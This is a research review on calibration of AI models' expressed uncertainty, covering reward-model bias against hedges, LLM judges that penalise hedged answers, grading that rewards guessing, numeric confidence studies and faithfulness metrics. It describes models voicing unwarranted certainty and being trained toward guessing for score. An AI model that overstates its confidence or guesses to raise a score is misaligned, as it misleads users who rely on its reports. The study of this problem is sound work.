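That lead is bigger than any in the preference datasets, and it involves no bias. The example shows that hedged texts can lose more often for a good reason. It doesn't show that raters were unbiased, because the datasets include summaries and open-ended conversations, where accuracy is only one of the things that matter. To establish a bias, researchers would have to show raters the same answer with and without the hedge.

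#### Silence and surplus strengtheners

Plain statements received the highest reward scores. This could explain why models don't say how certain they are, since a model trained to raise its score would drop expressions of both certainty and uncertainty.

They can also explain some of the surplus strengtheners, but only when a prompt demands a marker. The model then can't use a plain statement, and a strengthener scores next best. The models in the 2024 study fit this pattern, with a strengthener-weakener gap of 9 points when prompts asked for markers and zero or slightly negative when they didn't. If a model volunteered "I'm certain" in ordinary conversation, that would need another explanation.

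The evidence is also indirect, because Zhou and colleagues had no access to the reward models behind GPT-4 or Claude. They studied a public reward model and inferred that the others had similar biases.

### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng and colleagues tested more than a dozen reward models and DPO-trained models by varying the stated confidence while keeping the answer the same. They took pairs of good and bad responses from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They also put an instruction before each question asking for a confidence score, so that the number would make sense.

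For ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3, these are the shares of comparisons in which the high-confidence version scored higher:

| Comparison | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Good response, high or low confidence | 97% | 61% |
| Bad response, high or low confidence | 87% | 53% |
| Bad response with high confidence, or good response with low confidence | 59% | 11% |

ArmoRM scored the bad response higher 8% of the time when the responses had no confidence scores. Adding random, misleading scores to the end of the responses raised this to 59%, so the scores outweighed the difference in quality more than half the time.

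Leng and colleagues conclude that reward models favour high confidence regardless of the response's quality. This is nearly true of ArmoRM, which favoured high confidence only somewhat less on bad responses. A bad response in RewardBench isn't always false. It may be accurate but less helpful than its rival, and the instruction asks for confidence in the response's "accuracy or helpfulness".

The effect depends heavily on the instruction. When the researchers removed it, ArmoRM's preference for high confidence mostly disappeared, and the preference reversed in StableLM-2-12B, one of the DPO-trained models. One possible explanation is that a score such as "Confidence: 2" means little when the prompt hasn't asked for it. Even without the instruction, though, the reward model that the researchers later used in their own Llama 3 training favoured high confidence on good responses about 92% of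 the time.

It isn't obvious where this preference comes from. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence scores nor responses with them, so annotators can't have directly taught the reward models that a confidence score of 9 is better than a 2. The preference must come from something more general, such as an aversion to hedges that carries over to low numbers, or an association between high ratings and good text. The first explanation would support Zhou and colleagues' account, while the second would have little to do with certainty.

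### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein and colleagues tested how five reward models, including the one from the 2024 study, score hedging in words. They held that a hedged wrong answer should score higher than a direct wrong one, and that any correct answer should score higher than both. They compared answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" on four sets of questions: school maths, general exam questions, factual questions with plausible wrong options, and a mixture of reasoning tasks.

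| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | How often a hedged wrong answer beat a direct wrong one, lowest to highest of the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (used in 2024) | 9.4 | 27–39% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 6–63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 3–24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 1–10% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2–10% |

The average loss in accuracy was 22.6 percentage points. Accuracy is how often a model scores the correct answer above a wrong one, so the loss comes from cases where hedging lowered a correct answer's score below that of a direct wrong answer. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time, although it was the best of the five on a general test of reward models.

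A reward model that ignored hedges would score the hedged wrong answer higher than the direct one about half of the time, and an ideal model would always do so. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the hedged answer scored higher less than half of the time. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the factual questions, at 63%. That model also penalised hedges less on factual questions it got wrong.

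The reward model in the 2024 study seems to be a mild case. It had the smallest penalty of the five, and it scored direct wrong answers above hedged ones 61% to 73% of the time. The scores for bare openings implied a rate of nearly 100%, which supports the suspicion that the missing answers distorted those scores. However, this older model also had less accuracy to lose, because it picked the best response only 26% of the time on the general test, compared with 70% to 89% for the other four.

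Length may account for another part of the difference. The hedge makes an answer longer, and Fein and colleagues found in a separate experiment that most of the newer reward models penalise long-winded answers, while the older one rewards them. Length could therefore have reduced the older model's penalty for hedging and increased the penalty in the newer ones. The effect is probably small, because the hedge adds only a few words, whereas the long answers in the other experiment were nearly three times as long as the short ones. Comparing the hedge with a neutral phrase of the same length would show how much of the penalty is due to uncertainty.

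The experiment compares a hedge with a plain statement and includes no strengtheners such as "I'm certain", so it confirms an aversion to hedging but doesn't show a preference for expressed certainty. In a second test, which came closer to measuring that preference, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and checked whether the label the reward model scored highest correlated with its own success on the question. The highest correlation was 0.35, and for the model from the 2024 study it was practically zero.

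Fein and colleagues did not examine whether language models learn the bias from these reward models. Other parts of the process, such as the starting model and the training algorithm, could weaken or strengthen it.

### Language models as judges

Developers and researchers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Some training methods also use these judgements in place of human preferences. If the grading models mark hedged answers down, this training can pass their bias on to the models being trained, even when no human rater takes part.

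*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a test for this with two tasks. In the first, a judge marks 2,000 answers as right or wrong, given a reference answer for each. In the second, it picks the correct one of two responses to each of 823 instructions. The researchers had GPT-4o insert the most frequent strengtheners and weakeners from another 2024 study into the answers without changing the facts, and people then checked the results.

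Most of the five judges favoured plain statements, then strengtheners, then weakeners, the same order as in the OpenAssistant scores. The size of the effect varied greatly. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain, 90% when they had a strengthener and only 48% when they had a weakener. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the figures were 95%, 94% and 92%.

The smaller judge's harshness helped it catch 87% of wrong answers with a weakener, compared with 47% of plain wrong answers. But it did this by rejecting hedged answers in general, whether they were right or wrong. It may also have mistaken some of the phrases for refusals, since an answer that opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" looks like one until the end.

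Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct, and markers did not sway them. This complicates the claim that annotators are biased against uncertainty, but both findings can be true, because judging correctness is a different task from choosing a preferred response. A person might accept that "I'm not sure, but it's 53" is correct and still like "It's 53" better. Still, people can disregard a hedge when the task calls for it, so annotation instructions might make a difference.

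The penalty also appears where there is no single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025), seven language models scored answers to job interview questions. Each question had two answers with equivalent content, one with hedges such as "I think" and one without. On a five-point scale, hedged answers averaged 2.61 and unhedged ones 3.28. All seven models scored the hedged answers lower, and they recommended rejecting the candidates who hedged more often than those who didn't.

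Hedged answers scored about 20% lower than unhedged ones. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the unhedged scores are. The answers the study calls "confident" are what this report calls plain statements, so the result again concerns the penalty for hedging, not the benefit of adding strengtheners.

An interviewer might reasonably take hedges as a sign of weak knowledge, so Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedges meant to suggest a cautious style instead. They found complaints about missing detail in the judges' reasons for 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 unhedged ones, although the content was equivalent. Some judges may have mistaken a tentative tone for a lack of detail.

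### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing is better whenever it has any chance of being right.

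The researchers compare two imaginary models. Model A indicates when it is uncertain, and Model B is the same except that it always guesses. Suppose each can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly and would have to guess at random on the other 40. Model A scores 60. Model B gets about 10 of its 40 guesses right and scores about 70, even though it also gives about 30 false answers. A developer who chooses between them by test score will pick Model B.

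In one of the paper's examples of such guessing, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates and expressed no doubt about any of them.

The paper separately explains why models produce falsehoods at all. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers' theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. In their account, pretraining produces the errors, and later training fails to replace them with admissions of ignorance.

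The argument explains why a model would answer rather than abstain, but not why it would word its answer with certainty. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I think it's A" and "It's A" earn the same point if A is right, so the grading doesn't reward a model for dropping "I think" or adding "I'm certain."

Grading could also discourage hedging if the judge is biased. If a language model does the grading and marks hedged answers as wrong, as Llama-3-8B often did, those answers lose points even when they are right. This penalty would come from the judge's bias and not from the scoring rule, which discourages abstaining.

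### How to tell the explanations apart

The preference-training account and the grading account both predict that a finished model will express too little uncertainty, so researchers can't tell which is right by measuring finished models. They would need to train several copies of one model from the same starting point, changing one part of the training at a time.

| Change | Prediction if the reward model is the cause | Prediction if the grading is the cause |
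|---|---|---|
| The reward model scores hedged and direct versions of an answer alike | More hedged answers | Little change |
| The tests give credit for "I don't know" | Little change | More abstentions |

The researchers would have to count hedged answers and abstentions separately, which many existing studies don't do. Both changes could also have an effect, since the two causes can coexist.

The closest existing evidence for the first row comes from Leng and colleagues. As part of a proposed fix, they trained language models with a corrected reward model, and the models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of models trained with the ordinary reward model. This shows that the reward model affects the numbers a model states. A separate test is needed to find out whether it affects hedges in ordinary prose in the same way.

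Testing the role of human raters needs a separate experiment, in which people choose between a plain statement and the same statement with either a hedge or a strengthener added. If the raters penalise hedges on correct answers but not on wrong ones, they are behaving much as Fein and colleagues think a reward model should. If they penalise hedges on both, the bias comes from the raters. If they are indifferent to hedges but reward models trained on their choices are not, the bias arises when a reward model generalises from those choices.

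## Confidence stated as a number, and when models are underconfident

When a model states its confidence as a number, researchers can calculate the signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) without first turning phrases into numbers. In such studies, models are very overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to request an answer and a number together, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues do in *ConfidenceBench* (2026). Their prompt asks for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests the number separately, after the answer, and describes 70 as "moderately confident". In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu,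 Wen and colleagues (2025) show models ten questions and ask how many they could answer correctly before separately requesting the answers.

A model can also choose its confidence from a list of levels. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered seven levels, from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1, so "high" counted as 83%. The signed gap then depends partly on the spacing the researchers chose.

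Models tend to use only part of the confidence scale. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that all four models it tested stated their confidence in multiples of 5, mostly between 80 and 100. A model that never states less than 80% can be underconfident on average only if it is right more than 80% of the time.

### Models and people on the same problems

Sun and colleagues wanted problems that models were unlikely to have seen in training. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and combined them by logical rules into 10,000 problems with yes-or-no answers. All five models were overconfident:

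| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 |

Four of the models had an average stated confidence of 94% or 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. Their gaps between confidence and accuracy therefore differ almost entirely because of accuracy. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so its 59-point gap partly reflects problems that misled it.

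People who answered a subset of the problems were right 66% of the time and stated 70% confidence. They were no more accurate than the models when they stated 100% confidence, where people were right 81% of the time and GPT-4o about 80%. For every 10-point drop in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and 26 points for GPT-4o. Answers that were right roughly 54% of the time therefore came with a stated confidence of 50% from people and 90% from GPT-4o.

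Sun and colleagues interpret this as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which those who know least overestimate themselves most. A simpler explanation is that the models used only the top of the scale to express all their degrees of uncertainty. If so, a stated confidence of 90% from GPT-4o is a serious warning that the answer may be wrong, but only to someone who knows how the model uses the scale. Even then, stated confidence is a weak guide to whether any one answer is right, because it accounted for only 7% of the variation in GPT-4o's correctness.

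Most readers don't know how a model uses the scale, and a second experiment suggests that seeing its stated confidence can make them more overconfident. People answered a problem, saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Seeing a model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points but also made them 4.2 points more overconfident. If they saw the model's stated confidence too, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points instead, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

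### Hard tests and easy tests

All of these problems were hard for the models, so the results can't show what happens on easy ones. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on both hard and easy problems. Five were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

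The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the published results by the number of questions in each set gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of 9 points. That average hides large differences between the six sets. These are simple averages of the 11 models' results:

| Question set | Stated confidence | Right | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
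| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam | 82% | 94% | −12 |

A study with more reading comprehension and fewer logic puzzles could have found underconfidence overall.

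The logic puzzle results show that stated confidence alone is a poor guide to whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. GPT-4o stated 86% and was right 36% of the time, making it 50 points overconfident, while o3 stated 82% and was right 97% of the time, making it 15 points underconfident. Across this set and the three others drawn from exams and trivia, o3 stated between 76% and 83% and was right between 86% and 98% of the time.

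The study also dropped 54 answers in which a model wrote "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because the researchers had no rule for scoring them. These were too few to change the averages, but the results therefore leave out some explicit expressions of doubt.

### The arithmetic of the hard-easy effect

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer. It is 30 points overconfident on a test where it gets 50% of the answers right, and 15 points underconfident on one where it gets 95% right.

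Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have known it in people since the 1970s. It appears whenever confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. If a is accuracy and average confidence follows a straight line, c = α + βa, then

signed gap = c − a = α − (1 − β)a

Here β measures how much confidence changes with accuracy. With β = 1, the gap is the same on every test. With β below 1, the gap shrinks as tests get easier, reaches zero at accuracy a = α/(1 − β), and is negative above that accuracy. A model whose confidence is always 80% has β = 0 and α = 0.8, so its gap is zero where accuracy is 80%.

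Ordinary question sets are a poor way to estimate β, because they differ in much more than difficulty. The researchers behind the preregistered study built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. It gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, asks for a guess at the age of death, and asks how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. United States life tables supply the true probability. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

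p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from k − r to k + r

Sᵢ is the chance that the person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Each guess gets an exact probability of being right instead of being marked right or wrong, so luck doesn't affect how difficult a question looks.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by 46 points while the true probability rose by 82, a slope (β) of about 0.56. A straight line through these two points crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%. Bad guesses don't explain this pattern, because the models' guesses would succeed 48% to 55% of the time, compared with an average of 56.8% for the best possible guesses.

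The two kinds of model differ sharply, which the averages do not show. The study measures how much overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty and 1 means it does not change with difficulty.

| | Stated confidence | True probability | Growth of overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.17 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.73 |
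| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |

Claude Haiku 3 is a real case of the imaginary model above. It stated about 80% on average, and difficulty made practically no difference.

Some reasoning models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. A language model used to check the answers found strong signs of this in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But good calibration on this test did not require memorisation, because the checker found almost no signs of it in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose average confidence was within 2 points of the true probability.

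### A lean towards certainty, or insensitivity to difficulty?

The underconfidence on science trivia and reading comprehension is evidence against a simple bias towards certainty, which would make a model overconfident on easy tests as well as hard ones. It would be odd to call a model biased towards certainty when it states 80% confidence and is right 95% of the time.

Part of that underconfidence follows from the scale, which stops at 100%. A model that is right 98% of the time can be overconfident by at most 2 points but underconfident by far more, so almost any noise in its stated confidence makes the gap negative. This helps explain why the gap is negative, but it would not by itself produce one as large as o3's on reading comprehension, where stated confidence was 76% and accuracy was 98%.

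Insensitivity to difficulty explains why the gap changes between tests, but not the level of confidence that models state. If models always stated 50%, they would be just as insensitive but usually underconfident. Most of the models in Sun and colleagues' study instead stated confidence near 94%, so they would have to be right 94% of the time for the gap to close. One possible cause of this lean towards certainty is that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence.

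Models can be too confident overall, and they can fail to adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a question. The balance between these two faults varies. Claude Haiku 3 stated high confidence regardless of difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 showed little of either fault on LifeEval. Alongside the average gap between confidence and accuracy, it would be useful to report the difficulty at which the two match, because that figure depends less on how many hard questions a study includes.

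Other studies found an effect in the same direction. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports signed gaps for 12 models, which ranged from −2.5 points (Claude) to +41 on standard tasks and from +20 to +63 on hard tasks. Xu and colleagues had already found the pattern in three models from 2024, which were less sensitive to difficulty than people. Claude 3 Sonnet's calibration error rose from 2 points on high school biology, where it was right 90% of the time, to 56 points on expert-level physics, where it was right 29% of the time.

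### Confidence in its own answers

Models also state different levels of confidence in the same answer depending on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put an answer to an exam question in either the user's turn of a chat or the model's own, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested two sizes each of the open-weight models Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

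| How the model expressed confidence | Extra confidence in the assistant's answer, six models (points) | GPT-5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" when asked whether the answer is correct | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| One of seven levels | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varies greatly. For percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama model and 35 points in the larger Qwen model.

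Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. They contrast this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, because sycophancy should have raised confidence in the user's answers. The contrast is less clear than it seems because the user's message presented a "multiple-choice question (with answer)" and never said that the user believed the answer, so there was little to agree with. The two versions also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

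The main test is also better evidence about confidence than about calibration. The researchers presented each question's four options in turn as the answer, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model had not chosen most of them. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but on average it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. With so many wrong answers and so much excess confidence, lowering confidence in all answers will reduce the calibration error, even if the model becomes no better at telling right from wrong. Measuring AUROC in both versions would show whether that ability changed.

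The effect persisted when questions had no listed options. Stated confidence was about 10 percentage points higher for the assistant's answers on school maths, 8 points on common misconceptions and 17 points on an open-ended version of the exam.

In the preregistered study, the models were 17 points overconfident about the supplied answers. Some of that overconfidence may come from the prompt, which told each model that it had written the answer itself and should not change it. Given this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, while o3 stated 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were right.

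*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) found a smaller preference when no author was mentioned. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Part of the ownership effect may therefore be a preference for answers the model finds likely, regardless of who appears to have written them.

### The same answers under different protocols

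Kim and Kang mainly studied how much the measuring procedure affects comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities. They used answers from five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its verdict fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

The average token probability of an answer was 15% when the prompt was only the question, and 73% when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a "best guess" and a probability. Confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when measured with the question alone, but above accuracy in all 20 when measured with the original prompt. The same answers therefore look underconfident or overconfident depending on which prompt is used to measure their probability.

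In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change also reversed whether stated confidence or token probability had the lower calibration error. Most of the shift came from the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess gave results much closer to those of the original prompt, probably because a bare question can also be answered in full sentences, which leaves less probability for a short answer. Larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, also showed the shift.

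A model's stated confidence can depend more on how an answer is spelled than on whether it is correct. When Kim and Kang supplied two correct forms of the same answer, the models stated 11.4 points more confidence in the standard form than in the alternative. The average difference between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one was only 5.6 points.

Calibration also depends on when the model gives its estimate. Xu and colleagues compared estimates made before and after answering ten questions. For Llama 3 70B, asking beforehand reduced the calibration error on expert-level chemistry from 47 points to 22, but raised it on college biology from 5 points to 17. The model was right about 90% of the time in biology, so that error must mostly be underconfidence. Asking first seems to have lowered the model's estimates everywhere, which helps only where they were too high. Xu and colleagues report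 that their method cut GPT-4o's average error by 58.4% compared with the simplest prompt, but their table seems to have swapped two models' averages. The figures for individual subjects give about 43%.

Changing a single noun in the question can change the measured gap. In *Beyond Confidence*, all 12 models had a lower signed gap on the standard tasks when they rated their ability than when they rated their confidence. GPT's gap was 11 points for confidence and nearly zero for ability. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a changed prompt reduced calibration error in every GPT, Claude and Gemini model it tested as a judge, in both an older and a newer generation. A signed gap is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

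### Models from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published their results for 15 models in July 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. There were 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times.

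| | Right | Calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6.9 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 77% | 6.7 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 16.9 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 34.4 | 0.367 |
| One human volunteer | 71% | 5.3 | 0.105 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was at most about 7 points, since that gap can't exceed the calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on word lookup and spatial reasoning, although it is newer than several models that did better. Five of the 15 models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

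The underconfidence on unknowable facts is less certain. The better models often stated 25% confidence on these questions but were right more than a quarter of the time. The prompt had told them that 25 means a random guess, so they may have just been following the instruction. Some correct options may also have been easier to guess than the wrong ones. The human comparison is weak too, because it relies on one person with internet access and a minute per question.

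Another test, reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), found much more overconfidence in a strong model. The models answered questions as agents, using evidence that was either clean or buried. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence on 123 answers, with an average of 98.5%, and got 83% of them right. With buried evidence, it stated an average of 98.4% on 118 answers and got 81% right. Only one of its five less confident answers was right, so the lower confidence was justified. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

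Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a model on questions without known answers. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and stated a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, it attempted the other 87. Its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so they gave some indication of which conjectures it would settle. However, this selection method tends to favor overconfident estimates, because a conjecture is more likely to pass the 50% threshold if the model has overestimated its chances of settling it.

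These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 study, which counted phrases instead of asking for numbers and used different models, questions and prompts. In that study, 47% of the 2023 answers containing strengtheners were wrong. The nearest equivalent here is the share of answers given at 90% confidence or above that were wrong, which was 17% to 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that states 98% confidence when asked for a number may otherwise give its answer as a plain statement.

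## Whether a model's wording matches its own uncertainty

Faithful calibration, the agreement between a model's wording and its intrinsic confidence, is a separate standard from accuracy. A model that gives the same false date every time and sounds sure of it is wrong, but its wording matches its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls such errors "honest mistakes" and argues that only better knowledge can remove them.

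### Why accuracy is not the only standard

Yona and colleagues prefer this standard for a practical reason: a model can match its wording to its intrinsic confidence without knowing which of its answers are right. To match its wording to its accuracy, a model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which models do poorly where a warning matters most. A model that couldn't tell them apart at all could become calibrated only by hedging every answer equally, and readers would learn nothing about any particular answer.

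Another argument for matching a model's wording to its own uncertainty is honesty. A model trained on conspiracy forums might absorb a false claim and repeat it every time. To be calibrated, it would have to output something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which would misrepresent its own state. This argument is less persuasive from the reader's side, because someone who asks that model about a vaccine wants to know whether the claim is true, and a faithful "certainly" would mislead them badly.

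Faithful wording reflects only how consistently a model would answer the same question. "I'm confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" means that it might give a conflicting one. This helps readers only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right.

The two standards fit together in a simple identity, where decisiveness is the confidence that the wording conveys:

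decisiveness − accuracy = (decisiveness − intrinsic confidence) + (intrinsic confidence − accuracy)

Suppose a model's wording conveys 95% confidence on average, its intrinsic confidence is 75%, and 60% of its answers are right. Its wording overstates its accuracy by 35 points. Of these, 20 arise because the wording exceeds the model's intrinsic confidence, and 15 because that intrinsic confidence exceeds its accuracy. Wording that matched the model's intrinsic confidence would remove only the first 20 points.

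### Scoring an answer

Yona and colleagues score the faithfulness of an answer in four steps:

1. Split the answer into assertions. A reply that calls Barack Obama a politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961" contains two.
2. Give each assertion a decisiveness from 0 to 1, which is the probability a reader would assign to it judging only from the answer.
3. Ask the model the same question 20 more times. The share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion is the model's confidence in it.
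4. Average the differences between decisiveness and confidence, and subtract the result from 1.

For an answer with n assertions, the formula is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose the first assertion about Obama has a decisiveness of 1 and none of the new answers contradict it. The model's confidence in it is then also 1, so the difference is 0. The hedged birth year has a decisiveness of 0.6. If 12 of the 20 new answers give another year, the model's confidence is 0.4 and the difference is 0.2. The whole answer then scores 1 − (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.90, compared with 0.70 without the hedge. But if only one of the 20 gives another year, the hedge is unnecessary, and the hedged answer scores 0.83 while the plain one scores 0.98. These scores do not depend on whether Obama was actually born in 1961.

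The third step counts contradictions instead of looking for identical answers, because models often add detail. For example, a model that alternates between "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" when asked where Obama was born isn't unsure.

Google's Gemini Ultra, a language model, did the scoring. Its confidence scores for 100 answers correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels. Its decisiveness scores for common hedges generally agreed with a survey of how people understand those hedges.

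#### The conditional score

A simple average of these scores favors models that are usually confident. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.15 on the other 10, and answers all 100 with a decisiveness of 1. Its average faithfulness is 0.87, even though its wording gives no sign that 10 of the answers are close to guesses.

Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and give every band equal weight. The resulting conditional score is 0.55 for the model above, whose answers fall in only two bands. If the model gave the ten doubtful answers a decisiveness of 0.15, its conditional score would rise to about 0.98, but its simple average only from 0.87 to 0.96. A model that always sounds certain and has answers in all ten bands scores about 0.5, whatever its mix of confident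 and doubtful answers.

The baseline score for wording unrelated to confidence depends on the kind of wording. Yona and colleagues set it at 0.5, but a model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5, as in "there's an even chance that it's 1961", would score 0.75, even though its hedges would not vary with its confidence. This is because its decisiveness would differ from its intrinsic confidence by 0.25 on average across the ten bands. A model can therefore score above 0.5 by hedging more overall, without hedging more when it is less confident, so researchers also need to report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

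The formula also discards the direction of each difference, as ECE does. A low score can mean too few hedges or too many, so it can't show certainty bias on its own.

#### What the score showed

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions, one about people and works that are often obscure and one drawn from real user queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models produced no hedges, and their conditional scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. Even the highest average confidence on the obscure questions was only about 0.8, so the wording was clearly too confident for the models' own uncertainty.

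When prompts asked the models to express uncertainty, only two of 20 scores exceeded 0.6. The best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions, still below the 0.75 that hedging every answer equally could achieve. Decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, so the models sometimes hedged answers they gave consistently and stated doubtful ones plainly.

Asking a model to hedge sometimes changed its answer too. When asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter without a hedge, but answered "probably Alex van Warmerdam" when the prompt encouraged uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues later tested a much wider range of models, datasets and prompts in *MetaFaith* and also found that models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully.

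### Whether a marker keeps its accuracy

These scores interpret a model's words as people would. But a model might consistently use words in its own way, for example using "perhaps" when it is 90% confident. Its hedges would then still be informative to anyone who had learned how it uses them.

Liu and colleagues tested this with marker confidence, the share of correct answers among those containing a given marker. They measured it for seven models on seven datasets covering subjects including maths, medicine, law and common sense. They then used each marker's accuracy on one group of questions to predict its accuracy on another.

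| Source of the confidence estimate | Average calibration error (points) |
|---|---|
| The marker's accuracy on other questions from the same dataset | 8.2 |
| The marker's accuracy on a different dataset | 17.7 |
| A number stated by the model | 16.6 |

A table of what each phrase means for a model is useful on familiar questions, but on a new kind of question, six of the seven models had a lower error when they were asked for a number instead.

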